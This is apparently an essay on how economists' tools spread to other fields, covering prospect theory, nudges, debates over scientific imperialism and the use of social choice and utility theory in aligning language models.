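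It also addressed a problem economists already had. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais had shown that people's choices can contradict expected utility theory. Tversky and Kahneman tested a version of this on 98 Stanford students before a football game against Berkeley, and paid one in ten according to a choice they had made.

| | Stanford doesn't win | Stanford wins by 10 points or less | Stanford wins by more than 10 |
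|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, safe | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Choice 1, risky | $10 | $30 | $0 |
| Choice 2, safe | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Choice 2, risky | $0 | $30 | $0 |

If Stanford doesn't win, both options in each choice pay the same. Under expected utility, that outcome can't affect the decision, so anyone who picks the safer option in the first choice should also pick it in the second. But 64 percent picked the safer option in the first choice, and 66 percent picked the riskier one in the second. Prospect theory allows for this because it gives extra weight to a guaranteed $10.

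Some economists tried to discredit such results. Psychologists had found that people may choose one gamble over another and yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. David Grether and Charles Plott, economists at Caltech, listed thirteen possible explanations, including that the experimenters were psychologists, who had a reputation for deceiving people. They reran the experiment with real money and expected the effect to disappear, but it persisted. Because they had expected the opposite, their result probably persuaded more economists than another experiment by psychologists would have.

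In a 1990 article, the economist Richard Thaler, Kahneman and Jack Knetsch applied the findings to economics by testing the Coase theorem. They gave mugs to 22 of 44 students and let the students trade. Chance had determined who got a mug, so about half the mugs should have changed hands, but only one to four did in each of four rounds. Owners typically wanted about twice what the others would pay, as one would expect if giving up a mug feels like a loss. If people treat legal rights the same way, who first gets a right affects who ends up with it, even when bargaining is free. Plott and Kathryn Zeiler later found that the price gap could disappear when participants got more training and practice, so it may partly reflect confusion about the task.

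Thaler also had funding from a behavioural economics programme that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation started in 1984 and the Russell Sage Foundation also supported. The programme's members chose to publish mostly in the leading general journals rather than specialist ones. From 1987 to 1991 Thaler wrote fourteen columns on "anomalies" for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which many economists read. The members believed that anomalies alone wouldn't change economists' minds, so they also worked on alternative models.

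Funding can't be the whole explanation, because the Sloan programme was originally meant to support Simon's approach as well. By 1985 Kahneman and Tversky's approach had become dominant. Their timing was also luckier, since several areas of economics were in trouble by the 1980s and economists were becoming more interested in data.

### Did economics change?

Truc (2022), in *Interdisciplinary influences in behavioral economics*, used citations to trace how the exchange between economics and psychology developed. At first, a few people exchanged ideas intensely across the two disciplines. Since the 1980s, individual articles in behavioural economics have drawn less on psychology, but there are many more of them, so the overall connection between the disciplines has grown stronger. From the 2000s, behavioural economists also drew more on management and other fields, but their articles are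 still more closely tied to psychology than the average economics article.

In *How Behavioural Economics Relates to Psychology*, Braesemann (2019) studied 122 articles from ten prestigious economics journals that each cited at least two of the founding papers of behavioural economics. Their references to psychology journals fell from about 20 for every 100 references to economics journals in the 1980s to about 5 after 2010. He also mapped citations between these articles and similar ones in psychology journals. Six articles, about 1 percent of those mapped, received more than 40 percent of the citations between the disciplines.

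These figures probably overstate the retreat. Braesemann classified references by journal, so a citation of *Prospect Theory* counts as economics because it appeared in *Econometrica*. Once psychologists had published their main ideas in economics journals, economists could use them without citing a psychology journal. But later economists do seem to have worked mainly from the psychological ideas already in economics, with less interest in psychologists' newer findings.

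Critics said economists had taken only what suited them from psychology. Nathan Berg and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer called behavioural economics "neoclassical economics in disguise". They had a point, because prospect theory, like expected utility, predicts what people choose without describing how they think. Its formula raises probabilities to the power of 0.61, a calculation nobody does when deciding whether to bet on a coin toss. Some economists wanted even less psychology. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that economic models are only about choices, so evidence about mental processes can't refute them.

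Many economists now accept that preferences depend on a reference point, and experiments have become a normal way to test economic theories. Behavioural economics got its own code in the profession's main classification system in 2008. But economists mostly kept maximisation, and they took much more from Kahneman and Tversky than from Simon. Truc and colleagues measured economics opening to other fields, but this happened mostly later and mostly involved fields other than psychology.

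Some leading behavioural economists went further than their colleagues. Truc (2025) followed eight core figures in the field and found that some of the economists among them had moved away from economics. This let them try more radical ideas, but their work had less and less to do with economists' central concerns.

### Prospect theory in 19 countries

Many famous findings in psychology have failed to replicate, so it matters whether the ones economists borrowed are true. The 1979 paper relied on students and university staff in three countries, with at most 141 people answering any question. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of its 20 questions, updating only the currencies.

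When Ruggeri and colleagues pooled the countries, 16 of the 17 questions gave the same result as in 1979. When they tested each country separately, 247 of 304 effects (81 percent) were statistically significant and in the original direction. However, 77 percent of the effects were smaller than the originals. The success rate also varied much more between questions (15 to 100 percent) than between countries (69 to 94 percent). This is a strong result for a forty-year-old paper, but it concerns averages. Ruggeri and colleagues mention another large study of nine of the theory's paradoxes, in which nobody showed all nine.

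The size of loss aversion is much less certain. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision bias in language models, sets out three rival estimates of *λ*. Brown and colleagues got 1.96 from 150 studies, while Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got 1.31 from 17. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown's data and got only 1.07 for gambles with equally large gains and losses, presented in no particular order, which was too close to 1 to count as clear evidence of loss aversion. If everything else in the formulas stays the same, these estimates lead to different decisions about the coin toss:

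| *λ* | Value of winning $150 or losing $100 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | −24.2 | Refuse |
| 1.96 | −16.6 | Refuse |
| 1.31 | 0.4 | Barely accept |
| 1.07 | 6.6 | Accept |

So the claim that losses hurt twice as much as gains, which appears in countless popular books, may not hold in general.

Researchers also still argue about puzzles like Allais's. In a 1979 study, most people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. The second pair only divides both probabilities by four, so the switch violates expected utility theory. Some economists suspected that random mistakes could produce this pattern, and asked people to value gambles instead of choosing between them. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) shows that valuations can mislead as well, because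 the test can favour one answer even if people's departures from expected utility are equally likely in either direction. In 10 of the 15 cases in the earlier experiments, this bias made the effect harder to find.

In another famous result, people are told that a disease threatens 600 people. They tend to prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain when the options are described as lives saved, but prefer to gamble when the same options are described as deaths. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that the effect persists when the descriptions leave nothing out, which addresses the objection that "200 will be saved" omits the 400 who will die.

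Thaler's work on "mental accounting", the way people keep money in separate mental budgets, has a more mixed record. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, 90 percent of people who imagined losing $10 on the way to a show would still buy a ticket, compared with 77 percent of those who imagined losing a ticket they had already bought. The gap was in the expected direction but much smaller than in 1981, when the figures were 88 and 46 percent. A second classic result did not replicate, as people were not clearly more willing to travel 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 item than on a $125 one. Only about a tenth would make the trip in either case, perhaps because $5 is worth much less than in 1981.

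### How much do nudges do?

Governments were most interested in the practical uses. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein recommended changing how choices are presented without banning anything or changing prices much. An employer might enrol new staff in a pension automatically and let them opt out. By 2017 the OECD had counted 202 institutions that applied such ideas to public policy.

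In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 published studies and found that nudges changed behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to raise participation in a scheme from 50 to 67 percent. Maximilian Maier and colleagues then corrected the same data for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and leave out failures. The estimate fell to 0.04, roughly enough to raise participation from 50 to 52 percent, and they concluded that there was "no evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias" (quoted in Svorenčík and Truc).

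Small studies make this bias worse. Suppose a letter raises the share of people who pay a fine on time from 20 to 21 percent. A trial with 500 people in each group will produce a statistically significant result only if luck pushes the measured gain to about 5 points. If journals publish only significant gains, every published trial of this size will report at least five times the true effect.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of this problem by obtaining the full records of two large American nudge units, including unpublished trials. In a 2022 article, they compared these with trials from academic journals.

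| | Trials | Average gain | Gain relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 26 | 8.7 points | 33% |
| Government nudge units | 126 | 1.4 points | 8% |

The government trials covered 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges.

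The government figure is the better guide to what an official should expect, and it means that "no evidence" is an overstatement. A gain of 1.4 percentage points from rewording a letter to a million people means 14,000 more people do what the letter asks, at almost no cost. Some interventions also did much better than the average, such as the Michigan letter that listed the neighbours' voting records.

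Even automatic enrolment in pensions, the best-known nudge, looks weaker over a longer period. In 2024 James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues studied nine American plans that used it and found that it raised long-run saving by only about 0.6 percent of income, after accounting for people who changed jobs and withdrew their savings. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had both worked on such policies, had already called the results of nudging "disappointingly modest" in 2022. They worried that nudging had distracted governments from changing the system people live in, for example by making employers contribute more to pensions.

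## When does a general tool justify entering another field?

Kahneman and Tversky were outsiders when they published in *Econometrica*, and economists learned a lot from them. So entering another field can't be wrong in itself. Since the 1990s, philosophers of science have argued about when it is justified, often with economists as their main example.

### Explaining more with less

The usual argument for entry is that good theories explain many things with few assumptions. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, explains the motion of tides, planets and cannonballs. *Economics Imperialism* (Mäki 2008) traces the argument to the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who thought a theory deserves extra trust when it explains a kind of fact that nobody had in mind while building it. Whewell knew of no false theory that had done this, which Mäki calls an exaggeration. Economists can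 still say that their theory of markets fits Whewell's description, because they built it to explain prices and later applied it to elections and marriage.

On this view, the borders between disciplines are accidents of history. Tullock called the economics of charities and non-profit organisations a new field because economists weren't invading anyone else's. If sociologists had studied these organisations first, the same research would have counted as imperialism, but it would have been just as true. *The Reintegration of Political Science and Economics* calls the separation of those two disciplines artificial. It adds that applying rational choice theory to politics revealed gaps in the theory, so entering another field can also improve the tool.

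A theory's breadth should persuade us more when a false theory would be less likely to fit as many subjects. Suppose a theory has even odds of being true, and a true theory would fit any new subject. If a false theory would fit each new subject by luck only 20 percent of the time, three successes raise the odds to 125 to 1 in the theory's favour. If people could stretch a false theory to fit 90 percent of the time, three successes raise the odds only to about 1.4 to 1.

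Economics may be closer to the second case. In interviews that Mäki quotes, Williamson called it "so incredibly elastic", and Becker said he rarely found decisive evidence against rationality, because the idea is flexible and data are often limited.

### Mäki's constraints

Mäki thinks expansion is good science if it meets certain constraints. The first is that the old and new subjects should have something real in common. Gravity, for example, moves both the tides and the planets. A weight bouncing on a spring and the current in some electrical circuits follow the same equation, but they have different physical causes. Mäki calls the discovery of a shared cause "ontological" unification, and the reuse of the same reasoning "derivational" unification. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought derivational unification was enough. He defended the assumption that people maximise utility by pointing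 to how much theory it ties together, and said it didn't have to describe their behaviour accurately.

The second constraint is the importance of what a theory explains. Suppose one theory explains famines, strikes and elections, while another explains strikes, elections, tooth brushing and dish washing. The second theory explains more kinds of things, but most people would rather fund the first. Mäki leaves open who should decide what is important.

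The third is modesty about evidence. Any test of a social theory relies on many side assumptions, so the theory's supporters can always blame a failure on one of them. Apparent successes are fragile too. Ehrlich's estimate of the lives saved by executions did not hold up when other economists left out a few unusual years. Lazear called economics scientific because it "follows the scientific method" of stating refutable theories and revising them in light of the evidence. Mäki objects that economic theories are seldom strictly refutable, though he adds that Lazear did see a role for other disciplines.

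Mäki's later article *Scientific Imperialism* adds a fourth constraint, that newcomers should win by open argument and not by prestige or money. A politics department would meet this constraint if it hired game theorists because they explained something its historians couldn't, but not if it hired them because they bring in grants.

In Mäki's account, bad imperialists present their methods as superior and refuse to consider rivals. He admits that it is hard to find pure examples or to tell whether anyone has met the constraints. The last three constraints are also good advice for researchers who stay in their own field. Only the first is specifically about moving a tool to another field, and it has caused the most disagreement.

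### Markets without prices

In *Against Scientific Imperialism* (1994), John Dupré argued that economists' ideas usually get worse when applied outside economics. A law of nature is more impressive the more it covers, but economists mostly work with models, which people build to fit a particular kind of situation. Market models suit oil, wheat and houses, which people buy with money and can replace with something similar. Someone in love doesn't think another person would do just as well, so a model of a marriage market leaves out something that matters a great deal to the people marrying.

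Dupré's main example is a book about AIDS by Posner and the economist Tomas Philipson, which treats risky sex as a trade in which each person weighs the pleasure against the risk of infection. On this view, people who test positive no longer have to fear infection, so they will take more risks unless they care about their partners. Widespread voluntary testing could therefore spread the disease. Dupré objects that this treats morality as just another taste: "I like candy and fast cars, you like morality and oysters".

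Philipson and Posner conceded that nobody knew how many people were altruistic in this way, so the effect of testing was an open question. That makes their model a weak argument against testing but a reasonable source of hypotheses that researchers could check, such as whether people take more or fewer risks after a positive result. Dupré accepts this use of economics, and says that if epidemiologists had been ignoring changes in behaviour, as Philipson and Posner claimed, it was a serious omission.

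Dupré is more worried about conclusions that look stronger than they are because few readers check the mathematics. In the *Treatise on the Family*, Becker concluded that progressive taxes "may well widen the inequality" of incomes in the long run. Dupré found that Becker's progressive tax was a flat rate plus an equal payment to everyone. With a 30 percent rate and a $10,000 payment, someone earning $50,000 pays 10 percent of their income after the payment, and someone earning $500,000 pays 28 percent. This is progressive in a strict sense, but most supporters of progressive taxes want higher rates on higher incomes. Someone who read only the chapter summary wouldn't know that Becker had studied a tax with a single rate.

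Dupré later defined scientific imperialism as pushing a good idea far beyond its original subject, often into areas where it explains little. Mäki asks how anyone can measure "far", since Newton's laws apply to both apple trees and distant galaxies. If we call a subject distant because the theory fails there, it becomes true by definition that theories fail in distant subjects. Mäki also points out that new research of any kind is likely to fail, but scientists still do it.

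Mäki is right that distance from a model's original field isn't a good objection by itself. But Dupré's examples suggest checking whether the new subject has the features that made the model work there. Wheat, for example, has prices and close substitutes, which spouses lack.

### Why would a poor theory succeed?

The philosophers Steve Clarke and Adrian Walsh (2009), in *Scientific imperialism and the proper relations between the sciences*, shared Dupré's concern but thought he hadn't justified it. They thought critics had to explain why intelligent people in the other field adopt an imported theory if it explains so little. They suggested, in a passage Mäki quotes, that researchers trust ideas that have "proved to be fruitful elsewhere". Mäki adds fashion, status and competition for resources as other possible reasons.

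The history of economics supports some of these explanations. Corporate donors helped pay for judges to learn economics, and students at Rochester learned game theory because Riker had built the programme around it. The spread of these ideas is therefore weak evidence that they were right. This history doesn't show that they were wrong, however, so critics still have to show that a particular theory explains little.

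Clarke and Walsh identified two kinds of harm that could justify the complaint. One is that the newcomers may prevent progress the field would otherwise have made. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what the field would have done if left alone, and it might have stagnated. Mäki notes that a small group sometimes controls a field and shuts out better ideas, in which case an invasion may be the best way to break its hold.

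The other harm is that people may lose sight of values the field used to express. Dupré cites a study in which Robert Frank and colleagues measured how willing students were to cooperate before and after an introductory course. Economics students became less cooperative, while astronomy students became slightly more so. If this is generally true, teaching people that everyone is selfish could make them act more selfishly, which would make the theory look better than it is. This is a reason for caution when the subject is human behaviour, but not when physicists move into chemistry, because theories about molecules don't change how molecules behave.

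### Does equilibrium mean the same thing in politics?

*Economics Imperialism and Solution Concepts in Political Science* (Jaakko Kuorikoski and Aki Lehtinen, 2010) checked Mäki's first constraint against a real case. Economists and rational choice political scientists both use "solution concepts", rules for deciding which combinations of choices count as an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. The "core" also requires that no group can gain by changing its behaviour together.

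The choice of solution concept can change the answer. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla divide $300 by majority vote. If they start with $100 each, Anna and Ben can vote to take $150 each. Carla can then offer Ben $200 and keep $100. Whatever the division, some majority can do better, so the core is empty. But suppose only Anna may make a proposal, she may make only one, and everyone gets nothing if it fails. She can offer Ben $1 and keep $299. Ben accepts because $1 is better than nothing, and this is a Nash equilibrium. To decide which version describes a real committee, we have to know its rules, which we can't get from the mathematics.

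Economists borrowed the idea of equilibrium from physics. Léon Walras, who founded the mathematical theory of markets, compared it to a hanging weight that returns to its place after a push. Markets often have a similar tendency, since sellers with unsold goods tend to cut their prices. In game theory, equilibrium means only that people's choices are consistent with each other, and there needn't be any process that leads people to those choices.

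The best-known theorems about markets and majority voting are more useful as benchmarks than as predictions. Taken literally, they imply that markets have an equilibrium and that majority voting usually doesn't, which is roughly why Riker lost faith in a predictive science of politics. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen think this takes both sets of theorems too literally. Almost all economists admit that real economies don't meet the conditions for a general equilibrium, such as people being able to trade today in every good they will want in the future. The voting theorems also rest on unlikely conditions, and committees in laboratory experiments didn't keep cycling among proposals, although the theorems seemed to imply they would.

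So equilibrium has much the same form in politics and in markets, but it can have different causes. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen conclude that requiring a shared cause is too strict. Many voting models work equally well for selfish and generous voters, because only the order of their preferences matters. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen also consider requiring a similar structure instead, but think this is too vague to rule anything out.

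They may be too pessimistic. It rules out quite a lot if researchers say exactly which structure they mean. In the example, anyone can check the committee's rules to see whether Carla is allowed to make a proposal, and then reject one of the two models.

*Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory*, an earlier article by Lehtinen and Kuorikoski, similarly argues that critics need to show that a result depends on an assumption, not just that the assumption is false. The median voter theorem doesn't depend on voters being selfish, so the existence of generous voters doesn't refute it. Becker's rotten kid theorem, by contrast, can fail if the children care about free time as well as money.

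### Was it economics that travelled?

Amadae (2017) argues in *Economics imperialism reconsidered* that the tool economists exported was mostly game theory, which didn't really belong to economics. Older economic theory was about people dividing limited means, such as a budget, between goods, whereas game theory is about people who rank whole outcomes, such as war or peace, and choose strategies against others doing the same.

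Economists almost entirely ignored von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory for more than thirty years. Meanwhile, military strategists used game theory to study nuclear deterrence, and biologists and political scientists developed their own versions. Most economists adopted it only in the late 1970s and 1980s. Amadae therefore prefers the term "rational choice imperialism" and counts economics among the conquered fields. *The influence of economics on political science* (Sigelman and Goldfarb, 2012) gives her some support. It found signs that political scientists hadn't borrowed many specific economic concepts, and suggested that the influence came through modelling techniques.

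Political scientists adopted game theory before most economists did, so its record in economics can't have been their reason for adopting it. The name "economic imperialism" affects the argument for entry because it suggests that game theory had already proved itself in markets, which would have given political scientists some reason to trust it.

Amadae is right about Riker and nuclear strategy, but her account doesn't fit Becker. His theory of time is about how people divide a budget of hours and money, which is the older kind of economics. She also reads Robbins as limiting economics to resources that people can exchange, although he applied economics to how religious converts divide their day between prayer and good works.

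She also argues that rational choice offers only derivational unification, since game theorists themselves have said that nobody can test it. The bare claim that people choose what they prefer is indeed untestable. But once a researcher specifies what people want, such as money or votes, the model can be tested, and it has often failed.

### Trade or foreign investment?

Lazear defended economic imperialism as a kind of free trade. He argued that economists specialise in rigour and sociologists in broad thinking, so both gain by exchanging ideas, and that a voluntary exchange is not a conquest.

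The economist John Davis (2016), in *Economics imperialism versus multidisciplinarity*, answered that the standard theory of trade assumes goods cross borders while capital stays at home. In reality, English investors can own a French factory. France still exports the goods, but some of the profit goes to England, and the owners decide what to make. Davis thinks Becker's work on the family was more like this foreign ownership than like trade, because economists set up their own operation in sociologists' territory rather than exchanging useful products with them.

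Davis also suggests that economists at Chicago knew the trade argument was misleading and used it as cover, but he offers little evidence of what they were thinking. His analogy is still useful for asking whether ideas move in both directions and who chooses the questions. Economists' imports from psychology look like trade, while their dealings with sociology, which they hardly cite, look more like foreign investment. Such investment can still benefit the host country, so the comparison doesn't show that sociologists lost anything.

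He also warns that economists can make a theory look true by redesigning the world to match it. If experts design an auction that rewards only calculating bidders, they will find that bidders calculate. A successful auction is still worth having, but it is weak evidence of how people behave elsewhere.

### When the locals learn the technique

Coase, whose own work had started much of the economic analysis of law, expected economists' moves into other fields to be temporary. In a 1978 article that Mäki quotes at length, he wrote that a shared technique can help a group of scholars move into another field or even dominate it for a while, but that in the long run a common subject holds a discipline together. He expected scholars in the other fields to learn whatever was useful in economics. Economists would then lose their main advantage and be competing with people who knew the subject better.

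He also doubted that the advantage would carry over to other fields as well as it seemed to. Economists had done well partly because they could use money to measure what mattered to people. In fields without prices, they would "have to leave their strength behind them". Rothschild similarly argues that much of economists' exactness comes from market prices, which put butter, schools and cars on one scale.

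Coase's prediction did well in law, where law professors learned the economics and did much of the work themselves, and in political science, where Riker's students built their own models. It did less well elsewhere. Economists are still the main users of Becker's theories of the family, and Małecka cites research finding that his work on discrimination mainly changed economics and had little effect on other social sciences. One reason is that scholars won't take over a technique they don't want. Another is that economists have kept developing new techniques, so scholars in other fields always have more to learn.

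In "Epistemic Trespassing" (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne looks at the same problem from the newcomer's side. He calls experts trespassers when they pass judgement in another field where they lack the evidence or the skills. One example is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who made claims about vitamin C and disease that medical researchers rejected. Trespassers are often overconfident, because someone who doesn't know a field also doesn't know what they are missing. But many questions need more than one kind of expert, so Ballantyne doesn't want experts always to keep to their own fields. He thinks trespassers should usually be less confident, and that working with people from the other field can help.

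### Six tests

Newcomers need very little justification for suggesting a hypothesis. They need much more if they want a field to adopt their tool or a government to act on the results. The arguments above suggest some tests for that:

1. Can the newcomers say which features of the original subject made the tool work, and show that the new one has them? Coase would ask about prices, and Kuorikoski and Lehtinen about rules. The story of the rancher and the farmer failed in Shasta County because the neighbours there barely used the law.
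2. Has the tool predicted something that could easily have turned out false? Otherwise its wide use means little, as in the example with the 90 percent.
3. Does the result survive when the newcomers replace the assumptions that specialists consider false?
4. Does the tool explain the things that matter most in the new field, or only the ones that are easy to model?
5. Would specialists who had learned the technique, and had no grants or jobs to gain from it, still want to use it?
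6. Have the newcomers asked specialists what they are missing, and stated their conclusions no more confidently than the answers allow?

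## How have economists' tools fared in AI alignment?

Alignment researchers have borrowed social choice theory, utility theory and contract theory from economics and its neighbours. Computer scientists did much of the borrowing themselves, as law professors had in the 1960s. They have worked hardest on social choice theory, because training a language model usually involves combining many people's opinions.

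### Training on comparisons

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it to give answers people like, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator picks the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

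The reward model usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r* is an answer's score, the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

*e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

73 percent of annotators should pick the higher-scoring answer when the two scores differ by 1, and 88 percent should when they differ by 2. McKelvey and Palfrey's model of people who make mistakes has the same form. Training finds the scores that best fit the annotators' choices.

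The formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same set of scores, and it treats disagreement as noise. This is reasonable when annotators are checking arithmetic and one of them is careless, but less so when they disagree about how a chatbot should discuss religion.

### The Borda count inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators really disagree, the formula ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none.

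Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. For every 100 annotators, B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. B wins, although a majority prefers A to B. Fitting the formula to these annotators' choices gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | What the fitted scores predict |
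|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The best-fitting scores always match each answer's average win rate. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each rival, while B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C. B's average is 70 percent, so B gets the higher score.

This assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The mathematics was also older than it looked. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments and credits a 2009 article on voting with nearly the same theorem.

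Once researchers know they are dealing with a Borda count, they can look up its faults. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B by 60 to 40, and everyone ranks C, a clumsier paraphrase of B, just below B. A wins if A and B are the only answers, but adding C makes B win. Halpern and colleagues think this is a particular danger with language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that are close to others, but somebody has to decide what counts as close.

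Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60 percent claimed to prefer C to B, A would win with 120 points to C's 100 and B's 80. Paid annotators who will never use the chatbot have little reason to lie, though an organised group of users might.

B isn't obviously the wrong answer. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 percent put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring answers that few people strongly object to, and mention the old complaint that this favours bland ones. So the theorem shows which rule developers are using, but not that they should stop using it.

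Majority rule can also fail when a minority cares much more than the majority, as Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate with a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose leaving the grants out saves each of 80 richer students $1 worth of annoyance and costs each of 20 poorer students $100. With only two options, Borda agrees with the majority, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which makes the students $1,920 worse off overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much someone cares.

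They also tested a remedy, a reward model that estimated how much opinions about each answer varied and penalised answers that divided people. They trained this model and a standard one on a mixture of data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then had both score pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The standard model scored the harmful response higher 25 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the new model, whose accuracy in judging ordinary helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66 percent instead of 68. They tested reward models, not finished chatbots, but here the theory led to something people could measure.

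### Overruling a unanimous vote

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, dropped the assumption that every answer can get any score. Real reward models have to score answers nobody has compared, so they work from features that answers share. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features, and tested it against two conditions. First, if everyone prefers one answer to another, the reward model should give the preferred answer a higher score. Second, if the majority's choices between pairs form a consistent ranking, the reward model should produce that ranking, provided some set of weights can produce it.

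They proved that the standard method can fail both tests, as can a broad family of similar methods. The same weights determine every score, so the weights that best fit most of the comparisons may reverse a pair that everybody ranks the same way. If the two answers have similar features, reversing them adds little to the total error. Every standard voting rule passes the unanimity test, so failing it is more embarrassing than picking B over A.

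Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions. It starts from the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and adds the requirement never to reverse a unanimous choice. But their proof of failure, like the theorems about voting cycles, shows only that bad cases exist, not how often they occur.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, asked why RLHF works so well if it breaks such basic rules. Their explanation was that usually only one person labels each pair of answers, so the data contain no split votes. They proved that, without split votes, RLHF does respect majorities when each answer can have its own score.

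This corrects the theory well but defends the practice only weakly, because when only one person labels a pair, that person's choice is treated as the majority's. In the example above, the labeller has a 40 percent chance of preferring B to A, in which case the reward model will learn the minority's preference.

Xiao and colleagues also showed that if several people label each pair and developers keep only the majority's choice, training follows the Copeland rule. A then wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects already do this, though developers do it to remove noise and so may have adopted a respectable voting rule unintentionally. The drawback is that a majority of 51 percent counts as much as one of 99 percent.

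### Who votes, and by what rule?

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out a broader programme after a workshop in Berkeley. They wanted developers to choose deliberately whom to ask, what form the feedback should take and how to combine it. One of their examples has 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
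|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Option C wins under the Borda count. Option A wins if the option with the fewest first choices is eliminated and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice. Option B wins under a third method, which ignores the narrowest majority in a cycle. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method, so Conitzer and colleagues wanted people to compare the imperfect ones.

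Researchers have since produced many alternatives. Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores and aims to produce a language model whose answers would, on average, beat or tie with those of any rival model. It would always give A in the 60–40 example, and when majority preferences form a cycle, it gives a mix of answers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by how far they can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction. Nash learning has the best possible worst case. When people's choices follow their preferences closely, the worst case for standard training is at least about twice as bad, and can be unlimited depending on which pairs annotators compare. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training methods designed to match several classical voting rules, so that a developer could pick one.

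Developers have changed their methods little in response. Nathan Lambert coauthored the Conitzer paper and has built open language models. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, which covers preference data, he reports that almost everyone still trains on pairs marked "chosen" and "rejected", using the Bradley–Terry formula. He calls social choice "one of the rabbit holes I used to spend more time in". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between social choice and the newer methods as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

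OpenAI has done something closer to the rest of Conitzer's programme. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several sensitive questions. Researchers compared these rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

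This gave the public some influence, but OpenAI's staff chose the questions and made the final decisions. The published account describes no voting rule for settling disagreements between participants and leaves that problem to future research.

AI may also be replacing the human annotators who act as the voters. According to the publisher Manning, Lambert's book on RLHF describes how AI-generated data is increasingly replacing human annotation. An AI model may now compare the answers, guided by written principles. People still disagree about the principles, so their views still have to be combined, but this now happens when the principles are chosen, which a theorem about annotators' votes does not describe.

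### Do language models have utilities?

Researchers have used utility theory for a different purpose, to find out what AI systems themselves seem to value. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Each model had to answer with only "A" or "B".

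Each outcome *x* gets an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², because a model may choose differently when asked again. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of the choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. When models instead answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

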